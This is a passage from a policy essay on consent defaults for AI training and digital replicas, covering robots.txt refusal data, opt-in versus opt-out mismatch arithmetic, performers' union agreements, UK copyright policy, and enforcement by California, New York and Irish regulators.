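The *Bartz* settlement paid some authors who ignored the court's notice, because a co-owner of the book had filed a claim. A default can also protect people without anyone filing anything. If a platform may train only on the posts of members who agree, it may not use the posts of a member who deletes the notice unread.

An opt-in rule doesn't make people read notices any better, but it means that those who don't read them are left out of training instead of included. The imaginary platform notified a million members under an opt-out rule, and 5,400 ended up with their data excluded. Suppose it switches to opt-in, 7% of members want their data used for training, and the shares who see, read, understand and act on the notice stay the same. Then 1,050 members agree, and the platform has to exclude the other 998,950. Under either rule, the default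 decides the outcome for more than 99% of members.

Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, writes that people stay with defaults because changing one takes effort, many don't notice they have a choice or keep putting it off, and some take the default as advice. In one study Willis cites, more than 85% of new employees took part in a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, nearly double the share before automatic enrollment.

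### Refusals on five national webs

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on defaults for AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded, and 3,445,751 sites answered. Lawenda's crawler checked each site's robots.txt file and the other places where a machine-readable refusal can appear. A site counted as opting out if, for instance, its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained the newer line "ai-train=no". The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones.

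Lawenda then worked out who had written each refusal. Hosting companies and shop platforms often generate robots.txt files from a template, so a file that matches the template probably came from the company, not the site's owner. Help pages, archived copies and, for one platform, a trial shop showed whether the refusal was on by default or owners had to switch it on.

| Company | If the owner does nothing | Sites that refuse |
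|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | The site refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop platform (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | The site refuses AI training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, a network that delivers other companies' web pages | The site doesn't refuse | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | The site doesn't refuse | 0.19% |

The Squarespace figure is far below the 17% that Liu and colleagues found among professional artists with the same button. Artists have more reason to turn it on than the average Squarespace site owner, but most of them left it off too.

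On the Czech list, 78% of all refusals came from a single template. Without it, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, assuming none of the shops using it would have refused on their own.

These are associations, because nobody assigned shops to platforms at random. A merchant who picks IdoSell may differ from someone who builds a site on Squarespace. Lawenda's statistical models also use platform labels taken from the same robots.txt file that carries the refusal, so a Shoptet merchant who replaced the file counts as having no platform. This makes the default look more effective than it is.

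Still, evidence beyond the models makes a causal reading more plausible. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026. So many merchants are unlikely to have made the same choice within a few weeks, so the platform almost certainly made it for them. Refusal rates among Shoptet shops are also similar in three countries that word the copyright rule differently.

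It is less clear why more than a third of Shoptet's shops lack the line. If their owners removed it, the default is much weaker than it looks. Some may have, but the line was less than three months old when Lawenda visited, so it seems more likely that the platform had not applied the setting to every shop.

The national totals need more caution than the figures for each company. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely gets onto a list made from the crawler's visits. Lawenda checked this with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. In the sample, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Platform defaults produced 30% of the refusals in the sample and 71% on the list, so owners played a larger part in the sample. All these figures count what sites ask for, not whether AI companies comply.

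### Whose decision a default is

Lawenda calls a signal like Shoptet's "delegated consent" because the platform sets it for its users. One objection is that a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings hasn't refused anything. Some shopkeepers may want to allow AI access, since a shop can gain customers when AI assistants mention it. IdoSell's default blocks AI robots until the merchant changes the setting. Shoptet's default is narrower, since it refuses training, allows search and states no preference about AI answers. Nobody seems to have asked the merchants what they want, or whether they know about the setting.

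The same objection applies to the opposite default, because an illustrator whose host posts no refusal hasn't agreed to mining either. Either default is a guess about what people who do nothing would want, and a platform at least knows something about its customers.

EU copyright law permits text and data mining unless the rightholder expressly reserves their rights. Lawenda reports that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as such a reservation. A site's owner often isn't the rightholder, as when a shop shows a manufacturer's photographs.

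A German case gives platforms some hope that courts will recognise their defaults. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence under a contract. But an agency that sells someone's pictures represents that person's wishes more closely than a shop platform represents its merchants'. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by October 2026. If courts refuse to recognise defaults, most of the refusals on the Czech list may have no legal force.

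A platform can reduce the doubt by telling owners about the default and how to change it. It can also ask each new customer to choose, as Cloudflare has done with the owners of new domains since July 2025. Lawenda argues that a default with a disclosure reaches the most sites, while asking gives better evidence that the owner made an informed choice.

### How many people get the wrong outcome

Any default will be wrong for some people. One way to compare an opt-out with an opt-in is to count the people who end up with an outcome they don't want. In the Gallup survey of Meta's German users for noyb, 7% wanted Meta to train on their data, 66% did not and 27% didn't care. Let *q* be the share of the unwilling who object. Then

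mismatch under opt-out = 66% × (1 − *q*).

Under opt-in, people get the wrong outcome if they want the training but never get round to agreeing. They make up at most 7% of users, even if nobody who wants the training agrees to it.

If one in ten of the unwilling objected, the opt-out would give 59% of users the wrong outcome. If half objected, it would be 33%. The opt-out does as well as the worst opt-in only when

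66% × (1 − *q*) = 7%, so *q* = 1 − 7/66 ≈ 89%.

An 89% objection rate among unwilling users is a very high bar. Only 73% of the users in the survey had heard of Meta's plan, so if unwilling users were no better informed than everyone else, at most 73% of them could have objected.

The calculation treats all mismatches as equally bad, which they probably aren't. A willing person loses little by being left out of training, while an unwilling person may have no way to get their old posts out of a model. But the result doesn't depend much on this. Even if leaving out a willing person were five times as bad as including an unwilling one, 47% of the unwilling would have to object.

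A more serious problem is that the survey recorded what people said when they gave up nothing by refusing. Some of the 66% might not mind after thinking about it, and some of those who were indifferent might turn out to be in favour. Only the first row of the table comes from the survey.

| Want the training | Don't want it | Unwilling who must object for the opt-out to do as well |
|---|---|---|
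| 7% | 66% | 89% |
| 7% | 33% | 79% |
| 20% | 33% | 39% |

Halving the unwilling share changes the answer only a little. The threshold comes down only if the group of supporters is much larger, and even then more objectors would have to opt out than seem to do so under most opt-outs.

The sum also leaves out the 27% who don't care, because neither rule gives them an outcome they dislike. Their data may still be useful to others, though. Under opt-in, a developer would lose most of it, along with the data of willing people who forgot to agree, and the people who use its models might get worse ones. Lawenda raises a similar concern about platform defaults, which affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains for training models in smaller languages. Nobody has put a value on this loss that could go into the sum, so a person who thinks it is large can accept every number above and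 still prefer the opt-out.

The 7% limit is based on the assumption that no unwilling person ever agrees, but a company that wants the data has a strong incentive to get unwilling people to agree.

### Defaults that firms undo

Willis's example is a rule on bank overdrafts. From 2010, American banks could no longer charge a fee when a cash withdrawal or one-off card payment overdrew an account, unless the customer had agreed to this "coverage". At the banks a regulator had studied, the median card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27, equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000% if the customer repays in a week. About 14% of customers paid over 90% of all overdraft fees. Regulators chose a default because automatic enrolment had worked so well for retirement savings, and they hoped that heavy overdrafters in particular would stay without coverage.

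Heavy overdrafters were the most likely to leave the default of no overdraft coverage. At a group of large banks, 15% of all accounts had agreed to coverage by the end of 2010, compared with 45% of accounts with more than ten overdrafts in six months. At the banks with the most agreements, 66% of heavy overdrafters' accounts had agreed. By 2012, more than half of new customers at some large banks were agreeing to coverage.

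The banks had made it easy to agree. They sent stamped cards with a box to tick, put a button on cash machines and telephoned frequent overdrafters. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no, so customers could no longer keep the default by doing nothing. Those who said no could expect to be asked again. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed. In another survey, more than half of the customers who had paid an overdraft fee didn't believe they had ever agreed to coverage.

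Willis concludes that a protective default fails when a firm has a strong motive to undo it and can reach the customer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Under those conditions, the default is unlikely to work without rules that directly limit what the firm may do.

This conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. Most account holders stayed with the default, at least at first. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used a decade of data from across the United States and found that the overdraft reform raised consumer welfare. The two conclusions could both be right, because a default that fails the heaviest overdrafters can still help many other customers. Under a similar rule, credit-card fees for exceeding the limit fell almost to zero. This is roughly what Willis would predict, because banks had less to gain by asking customers to agree to the fees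 when the same law allowed only one per billing cycle.

A social platform that wants to train its own models meets all of Willis's conditions. It has a motive, it can put a question in front of members every time they open the app, and many people don't understand what training involves or haven't decided what they think of it. With an opt-in rule, let *s* be the share of unwilling people whom the platform gets to agree. If everyone who wants the training also agrees, then

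mismatch under opt-in = 66% × *s*.

At *s* = 50%, the result is 33%, the same as under an opt-out where half of the unwilling people object. An opt-in keeps its advantage only if the platform gets fewer unwilling people to agree than would have failed to object under an opt-out. That is probably still true for most platforms, but one that asked every week could erode the advantage. Limiting how often platforms may ask would make the default much harder to undo.

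Shoptet and IdoSell, by contrast, sell shop software, and the AI companies that want their merchants' pages have no screen in that software where they can ask merchants to change the setting. That probably helps the refusals last. A host that could sell its customers' content would have a reason to choose the opposite default. Reddit, for example, has deals that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts, and Surfshark found that Reddit offered no opt-out.

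Replica licences already work as an opt-in, since a company normally has no licence until the performer signs. But the company wants that signature, and it can ask for it by putting the licence in the contract that comes with the job. Performers may sign even if they are sure they don't want a replica. A protective default therefore protects a voice actor much less than a shopkeeper.

### Opt-out or permission in Britain

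Under current UK law, a developer that copies copyrighted works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, so a creator who does nothing keeps control. In December 2024 the government proposed to reverse this default with an exception like the EU's, which would have allowed training unless the rightholder opted out.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 3% of consultation respondents supported the proposal, while 81% wanted the law to require licences in all cases and 10% wanted no change. Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rightholders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so these figures measure how well opponents organised as much as what the public thinks.

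Creators' groups expected few people to opt out, because doing so would be a heavy burden for individuals, and rightholders feared that paid licences would then be "competing with free". Several AI developers expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would be nearly useless to them. The government could not tell which prediction was right.

In Lawenda's data, each side appears to have been right about different works. Very few ordinary sites opt out, as the creators' groups feared. The most popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often, depending on the country, and 31% of the German sites in the global top 10,000 do. A British opt-out would probably have kept many large publishers' pages out of training but left most small illustrators' drawings available, unless their hosts opted out for them.

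On 18 March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer" its preferred way forward, but it has not proposed an alternative. In August it replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the works they train on. The government promised not to change copyright law unless it was confident the change would be workable. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained in an October letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that it was unclear which minister was responsible for the subject. She also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, due in the summer, would begin. There seems to be no published answer. According to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), a leaked plan shows that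 the Australian government is considering an opt-out.

Britain has left its copyright law alone, which keeps the default that protects people who do nothing, but the law's reach is limited. It applies where the copying happens, and the large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. In Getty Images v Stability AI, an English court held that importing a model trained abroad did not infringe UK copyright, because there was no evidence that the model contained copies of the works. Unless the pending appeal changes the law, a British illustrator who does nothing has strong protection against a developer who trains in London but very little against one who trains in California.

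## Unions, publishers and other intermediaries

A company can get round a protective default by putting a replica licence in the job contract, but a union can change that contract before any performer sees it. Publishers, agents, platforms and collecting societies (organisations that license rights for many owners and share out the fees) can do something similar for other people.

An intermediary needs only one competent reader, so its members can benefit from terms that most of them never open. The long chain of steps behind a notice then shrinks to something like

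share helped = share covered × share whose terms the other side honours.

This assumes that the intermediary has won terms worth having. To do that, it must read well and be able to withhold something the other side needs, such as labour or permission to copy.

### The American replica agreements

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film, television and radio performers, says it went on strike in July 2023 partly because employers refused to offer fair AI protections. Its contracts since then have covered digital replicas, and the most detailed is the 2025 Commercials Contract, which applies to advertisements.

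According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary of the terms, a producer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and the performer must consent in a separate signed document or on a standard form. The producer must make reasonable efforts to get that consent 48 hours ahead, or 24 hours for a late booking. If the producer needs the performer on set to make the replica and first asks on the day, the performer may refuse in good faith. The producer can then end the job but must still pay for the day. This rule would have helped the British actor who was given a new contract on arriving at the set early in the morning.

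The contract also limits the deal itself, which California and New York do not do. Adam Coy's avatar contract shows the difference.

| | Coy's contract | Union commercials contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | Usually at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial made with the replica, plus fees for use |
| Permitted uses | Anything except three subjects | Uses in the description, for one advertiser and product line |
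| Finding out about a use | His partner's mother saw it | A copy on request |
| Afterwards | Not reported | Deletion within 90 days, with a written certificate |

A company that sells one face to any customer who types a script could not operate under the one-advertiser limit. The payment rule also works as a notice, because a performer who gets a fee for each commercial learns of each use when it happens.

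It is too early to judge most of these promises. Producers may keep a replica until the end of the maximum period of use, which is 24 months, and then have 90 days to delete it. For a commercial made when the contract began in April 2025, the 24 months end in April 2027. The standard consent form was also late, and producers had to write their own for the first several months, according to *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026), a note for advertisers by the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

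The 2026 agreement for film and television runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes that close gaps in the 2023 version:

- A replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan, now gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- Producers could already alter a performance without new consent if they kept to what was "scripted". The word now covers only a script that the performer had received by the time they played the scene.
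- Producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, but only for productions that start filming from July 2027.
- A performer who supplies their own replica must get at least the minimum day rate for its use.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" before they ask to scan someone, though they don't have to volunteer it. The rule is weak as a notice to performers, but it may do more to limit producers, since they have to come up with a reason they might need to defend to the union.

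The rule on strikes protects the union's own bargaining power, because a strike would put much less pressure on a studio that could finish a film with replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explained that under the 2023 contract, a producer could still use a replica during a strike to the extent that the performer had already consented. The 2026 agreement bars such use wherever consent is required and the performer could refuse to work. The Commercials Contract suspends all consents to new replica performances during a strike.

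Neither agreement guarantees that a performer can refuse a replica and keep the job. According to the FAQ, a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to one. The union argues that producers already did this, and that performers now at least learn of the demand in advance. Advance notice improves performers' understanding, but it may change nothing else for those who need the work.

The union has also tried to correct beliefs about void terms. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) tells members that an old fine-print clause about a "simulated likeness and voice" is void to the extent that it conflicts with the collective agreement. This resembles the letter that California's legislature dropped from AB 2602, except that the union can bring a grievance on the performer's behalf. According to the FAQ, no arbitrator had ruled on the point. Nobody seems to have measured whether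 the bulletin changed what members believed or did.

### Why the statutes accept a union or a lawyer

Under California's section 927 and New York's section 5-302, a replica clause without a specific description is still enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it or a suitable union agreement applies. The description is presumably meant to help performers who have to judge the clause alone. A lawyer or union can ask what the company intends and bargain over it, and the legislatures may not want to void terms that two capable parties negotiated.

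An actor in a union commercial loses nothing through the exception, since the contract requires a description anyway. But the statutes require only that the collective agreement expressly address replicas, whatever its terms. A union that won only one weak paragraph on replicas could therefore leave its members with less protection than the statutes give someone without a union.

People with neither kind of help depend on the description alone. The University of Glasgow's survey suggests that few performers have a lawyer. Young actors who sell an avatar to a marketing company probably lack both kinds of help more often than established actors do. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that it cannot control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship.

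Some union terms may spread beyond members. The law firm Davis+Gilbert suggests that advertisers who make both union and non-union commercials could use one consent form, based on the union's, for both. Non-union actors would then get a better form than the law requires, though not the union's minimum pay. There is no count of how many advertisers have followed this advice.

SAG-AFTRA also forbids members to consent to replicas in productions its contracts don't cover, so a struggling member who wants to sell an avatar for $1,000 isn't allowed to. The rule stops companies from buying replicas of the same performers for less outside union contracts, but that member loses the income.

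SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract binds all members, though few voted on it. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at about 19%, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) gives the yes vote as 91.42%. So about 17% of eligible members voted for it, fewer than 2% voted against, and the rest didn't vote. For them, the contract works like a default, and a generous one if the negotiators did well. Performers who want stricter limits can still refuse each replica, but they risk losing the part.

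### Equity's ballot and the offer from Pact

British performers started from a worse position. The Canary (2026) reported in June that the agreement between their union, Equity, and Pact, the film and television producers' body, contained no AI protections.

In December 2025 Equity asked more than 7,000 film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to get such protections. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports that 99.6% voted yes on a turnout of 75.1%. About 75% of all eligible performers therefore voted yes.

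The condition for an informed minority of buyers also shows why a producer would care. If scanning a performer is worth *s* to the producer, the protections cost *c* per performer, and a share *r* refuse to be scanned without them, granting the protections pays if

*r* > *c* / *s*.

The share, *r*, was tiny among software buyers, but with a share of 75%, a producer should accept any protections that cost less than three quarters of what scanning is worth. One actor's refusal barely changes *r*, and the producer can hire someone else.

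Actual refusals would probably have fallen well short of 75%. InPublishing reported that the ballot was only indicative, so it gave members no legal cover for industrial action. It is also much easier for a performer to vote yes in a ballot than to refuse a scan on set.

Pact nevertheless improved its offer, as BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* reported in January 2026. Equity kept open the option of a binding ballot. Pact might have improved its offer anyway, and Equity could also point to the American agreement. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that Equity treated that agreement as a global minimum. Equity members working on programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C also approved a separate deal with AI terms.

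Equity balloted almost 8,000 members on Pact's next offer from 16 to 30 November 2026 and recommended a yes vote. EconoTimes, citing *The Guardian*, reports that under the offer producers would need permission for each project, would have to pay when they use a replica, and could not use one during a strike where the performer's consent is required. Equity's public summary confirmed that the offer protected digital likenesses but did not include those details. If members accepted, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

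The offer described in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) has no explicit protection against training AI on performances, although Equity had asked for informed consent. Members could not vote on that omission separately. The offer also raises minimum pay by 24% for the biggest films and 9% for television, and gives performers at least 72 hours' notice for self-taped auditions. A member who cared most about AI training had to weigh it against these gains, much as an actor weighs a replica clause against the job. Collective bargaining gives performers a stronger negotiator, but they still have to accept or reject the terms as a bundle.

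Equity's general secretary negotiated the AI terms and, as one would expect, calls them the best in the business. A better test would be to repeat a question from the union's survey of over 2,100 members, published in October 2026. Only 13% of those whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured were confident it would be used in ways they would be told about and be happy with (Equity, 2026). If the agreement works, that figure should rise among screen performers after 2027, and by more than among members in other kinds of work.

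The agreement will still not cover people who don't perform under it. In an open letter of 30 November, reported in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), Equity asks the government for "personality rights" that would let anyone, including politicians and the public, object to an unauthorised replica. Equity has just negotiated its own terms, so it has less to gain from such a law than unrepresented people do, and its request is a fair sign that it sees the limits of bargaining.

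### Permission for AI training

Unions have won much less on AI training than on digital replicas. According to the FAQ on the 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA could not get a ban on training, and the actors', writers' and directors' unions all failed to get a rule requiring express consent for it.

| Agreement | What it says about AI training |
|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2023 | No requirement of consent |
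| SAG-AFTRA commercials, 2025 | Producers need the union's consent |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026 | Producers must notify the union of some licences and discuss them on request |
| Equity and Pact, 2026 offer | No explicit protection |

The 2026 film and television rule requires notice only to the union, which will certainly receive and read it. But the union can then only ask for a meeting, which may include discussion of pay, and confidentiality agreements may stop it from telling members what it learns. Producers also owe this notice only when they sell the performances to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains a model for its own use seems to owe no notice.

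The commercials contract gives the union a veto, which is a much stronger power. But if the union consents to training, this clause gives a performer who objects no separate right to refuse.

Collecting societies handle the same decision for writers and musicians. Each member authorises the society to license their work, and the society sells one licence covering all the works and divides the fee. This suits works that are worth little individually. If a developer paid £10 million for five million articles (invented figures), each would earn £2 before costs, which is too little to justify negotiating separately. Sweden's music rights society, STIM, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. One small customer is evidence that the arrangement is possible, but it doesn't show how much songwriters will earn.

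A collecting society can charge developers only if they need its permission. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and EU law lets developers mine works unless the owners have reserved their rights. In the EU, a society could opt out all its members' works at once by reserving their rights, without each illustrator having to learn about robots.txt. The reservation would still need to be in a format that courts accept and crawlers follow.

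Intermediaries' interests can also differ from those of the people they represent. A publisher that sells access to its archive gains whether or not its authors get a share, and a society has to choose a formula that favours some members over others. Authors in the *Bartz* settlement had to check the splits their publishers claimed. People who rely on an intermediary may therefore need notices about what it is doing.

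### One request to many companies

People can also use an intermediary just to deliver a refusal. California privacy law lets people authorise an agent to send requests for them, and the state's Delete Act of 2023 created a single platform where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their data. The platform opened to residents in January 2026, and since 1 August brokers have had to collect the requests at least once every 45 days. A broker doing only the minimum would have collected them three times by early December, which is too short a record to judge whether the data stay deleted.

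The platform replaces hundreds of forms with one, which should help people who give up partway through. People still have to file the request, so it does not help those who never hear of it. It covers only data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so it does not apply to LinkedIn or Meta when they train on their own members' posts.

Global Privacy Control, a browser setting with a similar aim, lets people set a preference once and sends it to each website. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *From Clicks to Consensus* that Chrome and Safari do not offer it and that it depends on companies choosing to support it. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because browsers were slow to adopt it and nobody could enforce the user's preference. A tool that can communicate a refusal but cannot withhold anything depends on the law to make companies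 comply.

### Decisions by a random panel

Kyi and colleagues propose replacing individual consent with "consent assemblies". Organisers would randomly select a group that resembles the affected population. Its members would hear from different interested parties, discuss the proposed use, and decide for everyone whether to consent and on what conditions. One of the paper's two scenarios is consent for training generative AI, where developers often want data that people shared years ago and asking each person is impractical.

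Kyi and colleagues model their proposal on the citizens' assembly, which Ireland used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Members get time and expert help, so they should understand far more than people who click through a notice. But Kyi and colleagues offer a design and a research agenda, and have not run a trial. They also cite a study in which 97.5% of simulated privacy negotiations ended in agreement within a few minutes. This shows that people can settle such questions together, though a quick agreement could easily be poorly informed.

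Dissenters are a harder problem for a panel than for a union, where each performer can still refuse a replica. Suppose a panel of 100 were drawn at random from Meta's German users, of whom 66% opposed the training and 7% wanted it. The panel's share of opponents would usually fall within about nine points of 66%, so it would probably refuse. A binding refusal would go against the wishes of 7% of users, and a binding approval against those of 66%. Letting individuals depart from the panel's decision would reduce both figures, but the decision would then be a default, and departing from it would still depend on people noticing and acting.

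The German users answered a quick survey question, so deliberation might also change panel members' minds. If it did, the panel's decision would differ from what the wider population thinks, and people who hadn't heard the arguments might not accept it.

An assembly also has no labour or rights to withhold. Equity could threaten producers with the loss of their scans, but a panel's refusal of Meta's plan would have an effect only if a law required Meta to comply or Meta agreed to.

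## Agencies that act without waiting for individuals

A panel's refusal of Meta's plan would need legal backing, which a public agency already has. The agency can examine a single contract or training plan and make the company change it for everyone affected, including people who never saw a notice. An agency's power over a contract term depends on whether the law only voids the term or also forbids companies to use it.

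### Void terms and unlawful terms

A company that writes a void clause benefits whenever somebody believes the clause and obeys it. If a court refuses to apply the clause, the company ends up where it would have been without it. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* that the law should penalise companies for putting clearly unenforceable terms in mass contracts.

Let *g* be what a clause is worth to a company per contract, *p* the chance that an agency punishes the company for it, and *F* the fine. If the clause is merely void, the company gains *g* and risks almost nothing. If including it is unlawful, the clause pays only when

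*g* > *p* × *F*.

If a violation brought in $50 (an invented figure) and the fine were $2,500, a 2% chance of punishment would be enough to cancel the gain. If the chance were 0.1%, the fine would have to be $50,000.

Some companies seem to value clauses that no court would enforce. Wilf-Townsend cites research by Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia, who found that some organisations kept using liability waivers after courts had struck down those exact waivers. One law firm gave its clients a model waiver for children with a note that such waivers "are simply of no validity" but might discourage some parents from suing. In Washington State, noncompetes are void for workers who earn less than $100,000. If employers cared about enforcing noncompetes in court, some would raise salaries to just above that amount, but a study of the law found no sign of this. Wilf-Townsend accepts that there may be other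 explanations, and that many companies probably keep void clauses out of habit.

There is a case for a penalty even when a company meant no harm, because its lawyer can check a clause once for every customer or worker who will sign it. Each signer would have to learn that clauses can be void, find out how to check, and then do the research. Making the company check takes much less work in total.

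One objection is that hardly any signers do this research now, so a penalty would create new work for companies instead of shifting work from signers. Companies would have to review many old clauses that nobody reads and that harm nobody. Wilf-Townsend thinks this objection has "real merit". It is strongest for obscure boilerplate and much weaker for leases and noncompetes, where void clauses have changed what people do or say they would do.

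It is also hard to punish companies under rules that change over time, differ between states or depend on the facts of a case. Wilf-Townsend would therefore penalise a company only for terms that were clearly unenforceable when the company drafted the contract. But judges might read "clearly" too narrowly, as they have in American civil rights suits against officials.

Replica clauses would often escape this test, because the exceptions in California's section 927 would usually let a studio argue that it was unsure whether its clause was valid. California's noncompete rule is much simpler, so it is easier to attach a penalty.

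### California's noncompete laws

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes for well over a century, but the California Legislature's *California 2023 SB699 Enrolled* (2023) includes a finding that employers were still having workers sign "clearly void" clauses. In 2023 the state passed two laws that made this risky for employers.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) made it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also required employers to send an individual letter, by post and email, to each person whose contract contained such a clause, telling them by 14 February 2024 that it was void. This covered current employees and former employees who had worked for them after 1 January 2022. Breaking either rule counts as unfair competition. According to JD Supra, the Attorney General and local government lawyers can seek up to $2,500 per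 violation. Daily Journal explains that the penalty can apply to the clause and to the missing letter.

If every missing letter counted as a violation, an employer that failed to write to 1,000 people could owe up to $2.5 million. That gives a large employer a strong reason to comply if it thinks somebody might check.

The other law, SB 699, makes it a civil violation for an employer to sign a void contract or try to enforce one (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). Workers and applicants can sue for damages or a court order, and if they win, the employer has to pay their legal fees. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB699*, would also have let the Attorney General enforce this section directly. The codified section doesn't include that power, but the Attorney General can still use the unfair competition law.

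The letters were a good test of what a notice can do, because they went to named people, came from the party that might have sued them, and had one simple message. Yet nobody seems to have measured how many employers sent them, how many workers read them, or whether anyone changed jobs as a result. The nearest evidence is the field experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which a release letter raised applications to a competitor.

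Comparing people who left a job just before the January 2022 cutoff with those who left just after would reveal little about the letters' effect. The first group got no letter and the second should have, but a two-year noncompete would have expired for both before the letters were due.

Iris Renteria's lawsuit shows the same problem with timing. When she left the food company Land O'Lakes in January 2023, a clause barred her from recruiting its employees for a year. The clause expired in January 2024, a month before the deadline for the letter. Renteria sued, arguing that the company should have told her the clause was void. In *Renteria v. Land O'Lakes, Inc.* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that she had shown no injury from the missing letter, partly because she already knew the clause was void. He recommended sending the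 case back to state court, where the federal rule on injury doesn't apply.

This makes the notice duty hard for individuals to enforce in federal court. Workers who need the letter may not know they were owed one, and those who know enough to complain about its absence have less need of it. But an agency can penalise an employer without finding a worker who was misled.

There seems to be no public case of the Attorney General penalising an employer for missing letters. The closest is an action over "no-poach" terms, in which companies agree not to hire each other's staff. The California Department of Justice's *No-Poach Agreements Hurt Workers* (2025) announced a settlement with PSSI, which cleans food-processing plants and had put such terms in 22 of its 24 California customer contracts, affecting about 6,000 workers. PSSI agreed to pay $500,000, stop using the terms and tell employees and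 customers that it had stopped. According to Pillsbury, the state sued under the unfair competition law and the old section voiding noncompetes.

The terms were in contracts between PSSI and other companies, so PSSI's workers could not have protected themselves by reading more carefully. The Attorney General's lawsuit took about eight months to settle and removed the terms for all the workers. The penalty was about $83 per affected worker, which may or may not be more than PSSI gained by making it harder for them to leave.

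### New York's rules for models

New York's Fashion Workers Act, which took effect in June 2025, applies a similar approach to digital replicas. Before a model management company creates or uses a model's replica, it must get the model's clear written consent, separate from its representation contract. The consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration of the use. Fashion brands and other clients that use models' replicas also need consent.

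These requirements are stricter than section 927, which does not require the description to include the rate of pay. They are also easier to check, because an inspector can see at once whether the separate document exists and contains the four details.

| Rule | Legal status | Civil penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, replica clause without the required safeguards | Unenforceable | None in section 927 | The performer |
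| California, noncompete in an employment contract | Void and unlawful to include | Up to $2,500 per violation | State and local lawyers, and workers |
| New York, model's replica without separate consent | Unlawful | Up to $3,000, then up to $5,000 for later violations | State labor officials, and models |

Models can also sue for their losses and legal fees, and can get additional damages if the violation was wilful. These lawsuits matter because a $3,000 penalty is small for a brand that saves the cost of several photo shoots by using a replica. It is too early to tell from the law's enforcement record whether companies take the penalties seriously.

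A model who needs the booking may still sign a separate consent form, just as Connor Yeates sold an avatar when he was sleeping on a friend's sofa. The law makes it possible to punish companies that skip the form, but it does not set a minimum rate of pay or a maximum duration.

### Regulators and AI training

The clearest example of an agency protecting people who took no action themselves is the Irish Data Protection Commission's intervention against Meta in June 2024, the same month noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta's pause kept the posts of every adult user in the EU out of training for almost a year, which no notice or objection form could have come close to doing.

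The pause was temporary, and most of the changes that followed improved disclosure. In May 2025 the commission listed the changes Meta had made after the review, including clearer notices, a longer notice period and an objection form that was easier to use. It also asked Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working. That report could include the missing count of objections.

The commission acted more forcefully against X, formerly Twitter, going to Ireland's High Court in August 2024 to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made the commitment permanent a month later. Again the protection covered everyone, whether or not they had found the opt-out setting. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into X's training of Grok on public posts.

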